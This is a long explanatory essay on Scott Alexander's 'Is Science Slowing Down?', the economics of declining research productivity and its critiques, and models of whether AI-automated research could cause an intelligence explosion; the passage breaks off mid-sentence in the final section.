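# Scott Alexander's "Is Science Slowing Down?" and the rising cost of ideas

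## What did the study behind the post find, and has it held up?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted the essay "Is Science Slowing Down?" on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in November 2018. It grew out of a conference that the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen had organised around a draft paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The economists had found that steady technological progress takes more and more researchers, and Alexander replied that everyone should have expected this.

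In the final version, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues start with computer chips. Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s (Moore's law). By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in 1971. The economists report much the same pattern for crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole.

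### What the economists measured

In the study, research productivity is the yearly percentage growth in the level of technology divided by the number of researchers. The level of technology is measured in transistors per chip, bushels per acre or, for a whole economy, total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Chip density grew by about 35% a year throughout, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity in chips fell to an eighteenth of its old level.

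An idea production function is a formula that links research effort to progress. In its general form it reads:

growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

α is a constant, and β measures diminishing returns. If β is positive, each further percent of progress takes more researchers than the last, whereas at zero the number needed doesn't depend on the level already reached. The exponent λ accounts for crowding at any one time. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because two labs chase the same discovery. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for their main results. They also tried three quarters, which makes the fall in research productivity smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

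"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" challenges a family of growth models, descended from Paul Romer's 1990 work, in which β is zero, meaning that research productivity does not fall as technology advances. In these models, a constant number of researchers keeps the economy growing at a constant rate indefinitely, and a subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate. A fall in research productivity would be evidence against all of these models.

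The study's finding depends heavily on what counts as an idea. The economists count proportional improvements, so a 5% improvement is one idea whether the chip previously held a thousand transistors or a billion. This is the usual convention in growth theory, and they acknowledge that it is a convention. In the working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) remark that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, which is a narrower question than the one in the title they kept. Alexander discusses, among other points, whether percentage improvements should be compared with the number of researchers.

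To measure R, they mostly divide research spending by the average wage of a college-educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. A less talented recruit who earns less adds less to R, so the measure already allows for some dilution of talent. Labs also buy equipment, which improves as the economy grows. In the models being tested, that improvement is just enough for a fixed number of researchers to keep growth constant, so dividing by wages is a fair test of those models.

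### Chips, crops, diseases, firms and the whole economy

The economists wanted evidence at two levels because there were two ways to defend the claim that research productivity is constant. First, a growing economy makes more products, so the number of researchers per product might be flat even while the total rises steeply. Case studies of single products test this. Second, research on each product line might yield less and less while new lines (steam, electricity, semiconductors) keep replacing old ones. In that case, research productivity should hold steady for the economy as a whole.

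For chips, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, and used patent records to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. The 18-fold figure is their baseline, and other ways of defining the industry give figures from 8-fold to 26-fold.

The crop and disease results depend more on what counts as research. In the table, the narrow measure for crops covers research on the seeds themselves, and the broad one adds crop protection such as pesticides. For diseases, the narrow measure counts publications on clinical trials, and the broad one counts all publications. The figures come from the 2017 working paper and are the same in the 2020 version.

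| Case | Years | Effort (narrow) | Productivity (narrow) | Effort (broad) | Productivity (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | × 23 | ÷ 52 | × 5.3 | ÷ 12 |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | × 23 | ÷ 19 | × 7.3 | ÷ 5.8 |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | × 11 | ÷ 3.8 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | × 6.1 | ÷ 12 | × 2.0 | ÷ 3.8 |
| Cancer, all types | 1975–2006 | × 14 | ÷ 4.8 | × 3.5 | ÷ 1.2 |
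| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | × 16 | ÷ 23 | × 5.9 | ÷ 8.2 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | × 24 | ÷ 25 | × 5.1 | ÷ 5.3 |

Yields of the four crops grew by about 1.5% a year on average. Research productivity fell for corn and soybeans, as it did for computer chips, whether or not crop protection research is included. For cotton, research productivity rose when crop protection research is included.

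The medical cases are the weakest of the set. Life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade, so the economists measure progress in years of life saved instead of percentages. They lacked spending figures for each disease, so they treat publications as the input, though other researchers use publications as an output. For cancer as a whole, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then dropped steeply. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one in 2006. When all publications are counted, not only clinical trials, there is almost no decline over the full period.

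For its firm-level evidence, the working paper used only companies listed on the stock market and took growth in sales, employment, market value and sales per worker as rough signs of innovation. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the sample, by about 10% a year on average. The main new evidence in the published article is a second set of firms from US Census records. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the analysis with three decades of firm data from China and Germany and also found a decline.

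In the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Both figures are also in the published version. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. As quoted by the website EdCentral, the published article concludes that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

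These yearly rates hide a large difference between fields in β, which can be estimated by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of A. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom, Jones and colleagues recalculated the results with two alternative wage series and got a β of about 0.2 for chip density and about 2.5 for the whole economy. At those values, each doubling of chip density raises the number of researchers needed for the next percent of progress by about 15%, while each doubling of the economy's technology level multiplies it by nearly six. Research productivity in chips fell fast per year because density rose some three-million-fold in 43 years, but per doubling, ideas have become harder to find more slowly in chips than in any other field.

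The exact values are not very reliable. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for estimating such formulas, warns that limited data, wrongly specified models and strong correlations between the input and output measures can make the estimates highly uncertain.

### Are ideas scarcer, or do they do less for growth?

According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), some critics of the finding argue that ideas are getting cheaper to produce, others that the measurement is flawed, and others that discoveries have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. These alternatives have also been criticized.

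The most substantial challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They find the same basic divergence in their own Census data, where real research spending by US firms roughly triples from the late 1970s while growth in sales per worker stays flat. But they object that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth instead of observing them directly. If farmers were slow to buy better seeds, yields would stagnate and the method would count this as a failure of research.

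Fort and colleagues studied two steps separately, from research to patents and from patents to growth. They matched US patents to Census records of almost every private employer in the country, starting in 1977. In the May 2026 version, they report that patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. The ratio fell among publicly traded companies, so earlier studies limited to those companies would have found a decline that doesn't appear in the full population.

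Patents also became more responsive to research spending. A firm that spent 10% more on research obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s. After allowing for each firm's research inputs, there was a significant general decline in patenting in only 2 of 18 specifications. One of those two, though, is the simplest specification, which counts patents granted and allows for research spending.

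Fort and colleagues also count breakthrough patents, to check whether the newer patents are trivial. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. An essay in the magazine Asterisk on the 2025 version reported that firms now produce three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977. The 2026 version makes a weaker claim, that breakthroughs per dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, fell back, and ended above where they began. The link between a firm's patents and its growth held steady throughout, but the part of growth that patents do not predict weakened, especially after 2002.

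The Asterisk essay attributes the problem to markets. It cites research showing that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before while less productive firms gained market share, and other research that traces it to lagging firms failing to catch up with leaders. Fort and colleagues are less definite, and suggest as one possibility that firms now learn less from each other's ideas. The market explanation does not fit some of the original evidence well. Transistor counts measure what manufacturers built, regardless of what customers did with it, and economy-wide research productivity was falling long before the 1970s.

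Patents can also be a misleading measure. Many firms keep inventions as trade secrets, and Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be becoming scarcer. The patent office can also change what it grants. The essay attributes a fall in the average patent's stock-market value to markets failing to reward good technology, but less useful patents would produce the same fall. Inflation of the input measure is not a concern. Fort and colleagues adjust spending for consumer prices, whereas Bloom and colleagues divide it by skilled wages, and Fort and colleagues regard their own choice as the conservative one for their purposes.

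A bigger problem is that one team counts patents while the other measures percentage growth. In Romer's model, with β at zero, every researcher builds on the whole stock of earlier ideas, so patents per researcher should rise in proportion to that stock. If patents per researcher hold steady, β is 1, and constant percentage growth still takes exponentially more researchers. On the 2026 figures, spending tripled and patents per dollar rose by half, so yearly patenting rose more than fourfold. The stock of ideas probably grew by much more than half, outpacing patents per dollar, which would put β above zero in these data too.

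The steady link between patents and growth has the same limitation. It relates a firm's growth to the *percentage* growth of its patent stock, and a bigger stock needs more new patents to grow by the same percentage. Fort and colleagues have a good case against the claim that each researcher now produces fewer inventions, but a much weaker one against the claim that exponential growth takes more researchers than it used to.

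### Do the results survive other data?

The economist Matt Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* compares the original cases with work by others. A master's thesis on machine learning found that the number of researchers in computer vision had grown about tenfold without visibly faster progress on the standard tests. In Japanese manufacturing, research productivity rose in some industries and fell in others, and the overall decline was not statistically significant. In German information services, research productivity was higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before. Research on cotton, wheat and some diseases before 1990 also went through long periods in which steady effort produced steady progress. Clancy's "mostly" seems right, and it fits poorly with the published abstract, which says ideas are getting harder to find in every case studied.

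Clancy also has a good reply to the complaint that the case studies measure the wrong output. Crop scientists do work on drought resistance as well as yield, and chip designers care about more than density. But for research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of corn research aimed at yield would have had to fall by 83% to 95%, and the share of semiconductor research aimed at density from 100% to about 5%. Some research has surely shifted to other goals, but hardly that much.

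Nintil, a blog on science and technology, suspected that one wasteful company might be driving the chip result. Intel dominates the industry's research spending, and it raised that spending 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD raised its own 2.4-fold. Nintil therefore excluded the chip designers and counted only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the firms that supply chip-making equipment. Research effort still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, whether adjusted for wages or for inflation. Nintil took this as a match for the lowest estimate in the original study, but the same rise over 20 years instead of 43 implies a steeper decline. Part of that decline may just reflect TSMC's growth from a small company into a giant.

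Nintil could find no plausible way to analyse the chip data that gives constant research productivity. It concluded that science may always have worked this way, and that the fault may lie with models that predicted otherwise, because the economy-wide trend shows no date at which science went wrong. The economists had not emphasised this point, but Alexander had said much the same in 2018. Nintil admitted having no good explanation for why discoveries get harder faster than the tools for making them improve.

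## What does Alexander argue, and does the argument work?

Alexander starts with an objection that many people at the conference put to Michael Webb, one of the four economists. The study divides a percentage (chip density growing by 35% a year) by a head count (18 times as many researchers), which looks unfair. The objectors saw no problem if you compare totals, since transistors per chip and chip researchers both grow exponentially, or if you compare yearly percentage growth, which is roughly constant for both.

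According to Alexander's account on Slate Star Codex, Webb replied that discoveries produce proportional gains. For example, a new material that makes transistors 5% smaller along one dimension lets engineers fit 5% more of them on any chip. Dividing a percentage gain by the number of researchers therefore gives a rough count of discoveries per researcher. Bloom and colleagues add that patent counts from most of the twentieth century fit this view.

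The objectors' own comparisons don't show constant productivity either. Density rose about three-million-fold while the workforce rose 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 150,000-fold. Comparing the percentage growth of each does give a stable ratio, about five points of density growth for each point of workforce growth. But that ratio is 1 divided by β, the measure of diminishing returns, so anyone who prefers this comparison has accepted that steady progress takes a growing workforce.

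### Three explanations and a default

Alexander recalls three explanations from the conference. One is that a few brilliant people make all the progress in a field, and they would have joined it anyway. Five geniuses working with 500,000 competent careerists would then discover no more than five geniuses working with five. Another is that institutions have become worse, with underpaid PhDs, endless postdocs, grant-writing and clueless funders. On this view, the academic system of the 1930s was 25 times better at getting research out of researchers.

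Alexander prefers the low-hanging fruit explanation, that people make the easy discoveries first. Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus in 1669 by boiling down urine. To make atoms of element 117 that lasted milliseconds, an international team had to produce a rare isotope in a nuclear reactor in Tennessee, turn it into a target in one Russian city and bombard it in another.

Each explanation corresponds to a different parameter in the idea production function. If extra recruits add almost nothing, λ is close to zero. Worse institutions lower α, and if the easiest ideas are found first, β is positive.

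Alexander's main claim goes further than his preference for low-hanging fruit. He says that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs should be the null hypothesis, the default that evidence has to overturn, and that it is almost inconceivable that things could be otherwise. He supports this by asking what the world would look like if progress did scale with the number of researchers:

- Psychology began with Wilhelm Wundt and perhaps ten colleagues, who produced perhaps ten textbook-worthy insights in a generation. Today's hundred thousand experimental psychologists should produce a hundred thousand.
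- The economy grew by about 2% a year in 1930. With 25 times the researchers it should now grow by 50%, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 should have earned about $50 million in 2018.
- Life expectancy at 65 was rising by two years per decade in 1930. By about 1955 it should have been rising by ten years per decade, as fast as people age, and nobody would die of old age.
- Ancient Greece had perhaps a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, yet it produced Euclid's geometry, the size of the Earth and the heliocentric theory. Alexander doubts that the modern West makes a thousand times as many great discoveries.
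- Shakespeare's England had about 1% of the population of today's English-speaking world, which should therefore contain a hundred Shakespeares.
- There were two local marathons in 1900 and there are more than 800 now, in a world with five times as many people. Records have nonetheless fallen at a steady or slowing pace.

Alexander's strongest example is the economic one, which is just arithmetic on the study's own data. The marathon example is weak because, as a commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out, speed is a misleading scale. The power a fast vehicle needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a car that goes 2.7 times as fast needs about 19 times the power. The same is true of runners to a lesser extent, so steady improvement in marathon times could hide accelerating improvement in whatever produces them.

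Together, though, the examples rule out the simple claim that the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers. Only the case studies of single products count against the more careful version, in which the extra researchers spread out over more products, so Alexander's thought experiments could not have replaced the study.

Bloom and colleagues start from the opposite null hypothesis to Alexander's, that a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. They reject it, as he does, so the two sides largely agree about the facts but disagree about whether they are surprising. The economists had some reason to emphasize the finding, since by their account the overwhelming majority of growth papers in the preceding decade assumed constant research productivity. But Alexander's default assumption was not new to economics. Charles Jones, one of the four economists,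 had proposed a model with a positive β in 1995, after pointing out that research effort had risen sharply while growth had not.

### What the default implies

With λ set to 1, the idea production function is

growth rate of A = α × R × A^(−β)

For growth to stay constant, R has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If A grows by g a year, A^β grows by β × g. So

steady growth of A = growth rate of researchers ÷ β

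For chips, research effort grew by about 6.8% a year and β is about 0.2, so the formula gives growth of 34% a year, close to the 35% of Moore's law. For the whole economy, effort grew by 4.3% a year and Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 in the working paper, which gives growth of about 1.3% a year. Actual growth in total factor productivity averaged about 1.5%. An economy growing faster than its steady rate should slow down gradually, as the US economy did. None of this confirms the formula, because the economists calculated β from the same figures.

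The formula does explain why research productivity fell so fast in chips despite their low β: chip research expanded very quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips, which are useful almost everywhere, made the expansion worth paying for.

Now suppose that the number of researchers stops growing. Each advance still makes the next one harder, but there are no additional researchers to compensate. If the growth rate starts at g, then after t years it falls to g ÷ (1 + β × g × t). The figures below use this formula for the two cases.

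| Years with a constant number of researchers | Growth in chip density | Growth in economy-wide technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 15% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4% | 0.2% |

In this model, the growth rate halves after about 14 years in chips and about 20 in the economy. By those points, chip density would have risen 32-fold and the economy's technology level by only 23%. Progress never stops, but it is no longer exponential because of the default that Alexander defends.

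### Could talent or institutions explain the decline?

Alexander rejects the few-geniuses explanation because a larger population should contain proportionately more geniuses. This is a good reply for ancient Greece, where he is comparing populations that differ a hundredfold, but a poor one for the period the study covers. On his figures, the US population has grown only about 2.5-fold since 1930, while research effort has grown about 25-fold. Most of the increase must come from putting a larger share of the country's people and money into research, which might make the average recruit worse.

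Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. They can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from pay. Over that period, the number of researchers rose about sixfold, and graduates' share of the workforce rose from 10% to 37%. If the expansion of college brought in less able students, graduates' earnings should have become more spread out, and they did. Ekerdt and Wu also tracked job changes and found that people who left research earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than average.

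Nearly all of the estimated decline in researchers' average ability comes from the expansion of college. Researchers became a smaller share of graduates, which slightly raised the average.

This exposes a gap in the original study's adjustment for talent, which divides research spending by the average graduate wage. The adjustment corrects for weaker recruits only if researchers get worse relative to other graduates. If all graduates get worse together, researchers' pay and the average wage are both lower than they would have been, and the division just gives the number of researchers.

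The correction lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93, assuming technology growth of 1.5% a year. The number of researchers grew by about 2.6% a year, but Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' combined ability grew by only about 1.4%. (Their starting figure of 1.72 is below 3.4 because they count researchers since 1960, while Bloom and colleagues use wage-adjusted spending since 1930.) With a β close to 1, a researcher of given ability adds about the same absolute amount to the technology level as before, and this is a smaller percentage only because the level is higher. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, the economy-wide decline comes from falling average ability and from the convention of measuring growth in percentages, which the conference audience complained about, and there is little sign that each new step is harder than the last.

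This argument relies heavily on one estimate. Ekerdt and Wu assume that graduates' earnings became more spread out entirely because of selection, but there could be other reasons. They acknowledge this assumption and note that it could bias their estimate in either direction. Their model does agree with an earlier estimate by Carneiro and Lee of how much college expansion lowered graduates' average ability.

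In a later appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add two pieces of evidence that don't come from wage data. Between two cohorts of a long-running US survey, the test scores of people who became scientists and engineers shifted downwards, while those of other workers did not. Among patents granted in the same year, inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Less experience could explain part of the citation gap, as could the growing amount that a newcomer has to learn before contributing. The latter is closer to the low-hanging fruit explanation than to falling talent.

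Some of these causes reinforce each other. A historical linguist commenting on Slate Star Codex observed that into the 1970s a merely competent scholar could make a fairly major advance by writing five hundred pages on the Tocharian noun. Now that someone has written those pages, competent scholars have much less to do. Whether a field needs geniuses depends on how much easy work remains, so λ and β may not be separable in practice.

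Alexander dismisses the institutional explanation because institutions would have had to get steadily worse, everywhere and in every field, since Athens. This shows that bad institutions can't be the whole story over 2,500 years, but they could still have contributed to the decline since the 1930s, and reform could still help. In the formula, a reform that doubled every researcher's output would double α. Growth would jump and then drift back to its old rate, but the technology level would be permanently higher than without the reform, by a factor of 2^(1/β). With a β of 3.4 the lasting gain is 23%, and with Ekerdt and Wu's 0.93 the level slightly more than doubles.

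At the end of the conference, almost everyone raised a hand to say that a concerted effort could fix the problem, and Alexander worried that they were insane. He is probably right if fixing it means permanently restoring the research productivity of the 1930s. But a permanent 23% gain in what an economy can produce would justify a lot of effort.

*Scientific slowdown is not inevitable*, in the magazine Works in Progress, also disputes the fatalism. It describes the popular low-hanging fruit story, in which research productivity must fall because people can invent fire or the wheel only once. That story is weak because discoveries also supply tools and open up new fields. β measures the net effect of using up easy discoveries and gaining these tools and fields, so its size has to be estimated from data. Still, economy-wide research productivity has fallen since the 1930s even though new fields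 have kept appearing.

### Are there a hundred Shakespeares?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the most sustained attempt to support Alexander's comparison with the arts. In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that the most admired figures in both art and science come disproportionately from long ago, given how much population and education have grown since. He calls his explanation "innovation as mining", meaning that ideas naturally get harder to find, in music as in physics. In *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find*, he cites Alexander's post and also concludes that stagnation is the default, not a sign of a failing culture.

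Karnofsky's data measure critical acclaim, which may not reflect quality. After readers objected, he conceded in a follow-up post on Cold Takes that he had understated the possibility that critics have bad taste, and said that plenty of today's music is as impressive or enjoyable as Beethoven's. Lewis (2019), in *Is old art obsolete?*, argues that the best art since about 1930 should be better than what came before, because more people are alive who could have artistic talent and more of them can afford to use it. Lewis adds that athletes have improved steadily wherever their performance can be measured, and that audiences mostly choose newer work even though the classics are easy to get.

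Lewis and Alexander draw opposite conclusions from sport because Lewis looks at the level of performance and Alexander at how fast it improves. Today's best marathon runners are far better than those of 1900, even if records fall no faster. There could likewise be a hundred living writers as good as Shakespeare, none of whom gets credit for inventing what he invented. Alexander says hindsight makes the Shakespeare example hard to judge, but the example adds little to his argument, which doesn't depend on it.

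### Straight lines and faster science

Someone at the conference asked Alexander whether, if steady progress takes exponentially more researchers, science would stagnate once everyone who could become a researcher had done so. He replied that the "Gods Of Straight Lines" are stronger than the "Gods Of The Copybook Headings". The copybook headings come from a Kipling poem, where they stand for old proverbial wisdom. Alexander means that people who use common sense to predict the end of an exponential trend have a bad record.

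Alexander's main example is a futurist in 1970 who hears that chips will hold a million transistors in 20 years and ten billion in 40, and scoffs at both predictions. Another is an ancient Greek who hears that the world economy will be fifty thousand times larger in two thousand years. Alexander grants that trends sometimes break, as they did in the Dark Ages and the Industrial Revolution, and that Moore's law seemed to be slowing by 2018.

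People remember these trends because they held, but others have failed. A commenter on Slate Star Codex recalled a May 1961 article in the magazine *Analog* that extended trend lines to faster-than-light travel by the 1990s. Another commenter noted that the top speed of human travel rose rapidly from the 1840s until 1968 and was no higher half a century later.

A more serious problem is that steady progress in chips depended on steady growth in the number of researchers. The questioner was applying Alexander's own null hypothesis, which implies that progress in chips must slow once growth in the number of researchers does. If the research workforce can grow only as fast as the population, at 1% a year, Ekerdt and Wu calculate long-run income growth of about 0.6% a year without their correction for ability and 1.1% with it. If the population is constant, income growth falls towards zero.

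The limit is still far off, however. By Ekerdt and Wu's count, researchers made up only 1.4% of the US labour force in 2017. Even if their number doubled every 13 years and the workforce stayed the same size, it would take about 80 years for everyone in it to become a researcher. Alexander's other answer was that AI might do the research, in which case human population would no longer be the limit.

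Alexander closes by doubting that faster science is desirable. Had someone "solved" the problem in classical Athens, he writes, Attila the Hun would have had nuclear weapons. A later work on AI-driven research, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), raises a similar worry by imagining the technology and politics of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In this scenario, the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. Human thought and institutional schedules don't speed up with technology, so people have less time for each decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that faster progress would bring dangers people should prepare for, without concluding that it would be worse overall.

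Alexander's worry is hard to reconcile with his fatalism, because if no reform can change the pace of science, nobody needs to be warned against reforming it. He sees part of the problem. He asks whether Francis Bacon was wasting his time inventing the scientific method, or whether studying the straight lines is what keeps them straight, and says he doesn't know. He doesn't consider that, under the formula, a reform could speed up progress for a while and permanently raise the level of technology without changing the long-run growth rate. This would resolve the conflict, because even a temporary speedup is enough to make dangerous weapons arrive sooner.

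## What happens if AI does the research?

In the 2018 post, Alexander suggests that AI might do the research. He bases this on a survey in which AI researchers expected AI to start doing science in about thirty years and to overtake human researchers in every field shortly afterwards. He treats AI as a way to keep the trend line straight, but it could also bend the line upwards. Better technology no longer makes the human population grow faster, but it would make the number of AIs doing research grow faster, because better software and cheaper chips let more copies run.

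### Turning money into researchers

Alexander took up this possibility five months later in *1960* (2019), an essay subtitled "The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled". He credits most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. The essay begins with the physicist Heinz von Foerster, who in 1960 published an equation that fitted world population from the Stone Age to his own day. In his model, people invent things, inventions raise the food supply, and more food supports more people. This growth is hyperbolic, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Von Foerster's date, mostly a joke, was Friday, 13 November 2026.

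Population left this path almost as soon as he had published, because people started having fewer children than they could feed. The world economy, which had been doubling faster and faster for millennia, also stopped accelerating around 1960. Alexander argues that money used to turn into food, food into people, and people into inventors, but later it turned into machines such as tractors, which can't invent things. AI could restore the link, since money buys computers and computers can run AI researchers. Alexander concludes that hyperbolic growth would then resume until it hit some other bottleneck, even if the AI were not much smarter than humans.

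This argument has a gap. Alexander says in the essay that a constant population should produce a constant growth rate, which is Romer's assumption that β is zero. But the null hypothesis he defended in November implies that growth slows when the population is constant. He mentions low-hanging fruit in a parenthesis but leaves it out of the feedback loop, where it could determine the outcome.

In 2023, on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reviewed a forecasting model that does include it. Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Alexander quotes a worked example from Davidson about what happens next:

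- About 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years.
- By the time AI can do the research itself, the easy discoveries are gone and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.
- A tenth of the computing power that trained this AI is enough to run 100 million copies of it, each as productive as a human researcher.

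A hundred million AIs would do four million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. Davidson's own figure is about a month. Both figures assume that 5,000 times as many researchers work 5,000 times as fast. With a λ of three quarters, they would work only about 600 times as fast, and the doubling would take four months instead of two weeks.

The second doubling starts with twice as many AIs but a harder problem, so it could take more or less time than the first.

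### When does the loop accelerate?

Davidson and Daniel Eth explain this with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A fixed amount of hardware at first runs one AI, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware runs two AIs.

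Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months, and the third takes 18 papers, which four AIs write in four and a half. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point the software would in theory be infinitely efficient.

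Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The number of AIs doubles each time, so the outcome depends on whether the work needed for each doubling grows by a factor of more than two or less than two.

The idea production function gives the same result. Let A be the efficiency of AI software:

growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

With fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers is proportional to the efficiency of the software, so R = c × A, where c is a constant. Substituting this for R gives

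growth rate of A = α × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Only the last factor changes over time. If λ is greater than β, growth gets faster as the software improves, which is an intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential.

With human researchers, any positive β means that growth slows unless the workforce keeps growing. AI researchers' work increases their own number, so growth can explode even when β is positive. The finding by Bloom and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. Whether one happens depends on the size of β, which varies enormously between fields.

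The formula also fits poorly with Alexander's faith in straight lines. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, steady exponential growth requires λ and β to be exactly equal, which would be quite a coincidence. Forethought suggests that growth could still be steady if people restricted AI research when progress felt too fast and lifted the restrictions when it felt too slow, much as governments tightened and eased Covid lockdowns.

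### How fast do ideas get harder to find in AI software?

Forethought measures diminishing returns with a ratio called r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the formula, r is λ divided by β, so the threshold for an explosion is an r of 1. The objectors at the 2018 conference wanted essentially this comparison, and it is the right one to use here.

Most of the estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in research effort. The last column gives the corresponding β if λ is 1.

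| Field | Central estimate of r | β |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems (satisfiability) | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Computer vision is the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so we can't tell from it which side of the threshold AI software is on.

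Forethought then adjusts the vision estimate, which covers only the efficiency of training. Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, multiply those gains and might raise r by up to a factor of two. Software progress also gives AI new abilities, which might raise r by another factor of two. With these adjustments, Forethought's best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

But all the data come from years when computing power was growing fast. Researchers need computers for their experiments, and each new scale of hardware may have made a new set of discoveries easy. Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with constant hardware.

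I would not put much weight on the exact endpoints, since the factors of two are judgements and not measurements.

The estimates of r may also be too low, because they use head counts to measure research effort. If AI researchers became less able on average as their field expanded, as Ekerdt and Wu found for US researchers in general, true research effort grew more slowly than the head count.

Software could still improve quickly even if progress fizzles. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold within a year. With an r of 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

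Software is only one of the ways in which AI could improve AI. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds for three feedback loops, leaving aside regulation and other human limits:

| Feedback loop | Odds that it accelerates alone | Odds when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | 50% | – |
| AI designs better chips | 65% | 75% |
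| AI and robots build more chips | 80% | 90% |

The combined odds are higher because the r values of the loops add up, and only the total has to exceed 1.

For chip design, the historical r is about 5, which matches a β of 0.2. Forethought cuts this to 3 because human thinking makes up only about 60% of the inputs to hardware research. It then doubles r to 6 because better chips allow more capable AI as well as more copies, and lowers it to 4 because r falls as researchers use up the easy ideas. An r of 4 would be far above the threshold, so odds of only 65% imply serious doubt about these adjustments and about how much further current chip technology can improve.

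In chip production, r is already about 1, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Any improvement in the robots themselves pushes r higher.

### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts these loops into a single growth model. The model has several research sectors, each with its own β, and progress in one can make research in the others more productive. Growth explodes if two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns: technological feedback, in which AI improves the software and chips it runs on, and economic feedback, in which a richer economy can pay for more research.

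A simplified version of their condition shows how the terms fit together. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in a field, and a constant number of humans do the rest. In the standard formula for combining the two, 1% more AI labour adds f% to research effort. With λ set to 1, this eventually raises the field's technology by f ÷ β percent. The total amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency, chip performance per dollar and the money spent on chips, so gains in all three add up. Growth accelerates if 1% more AI labour leads to more than another 1%:

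f(software) ÷ β(software) + f(chips) ÷ β(chips) + E > 1

E stands for the economic feedback, the percentage by which output, and with it spending on AI, rises when AI labour rises by 1%.

Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy as a whole. Full automation of software research therefore contributes 1 to the sum, while full automation of chip research contributes 5. The thresholds follow:

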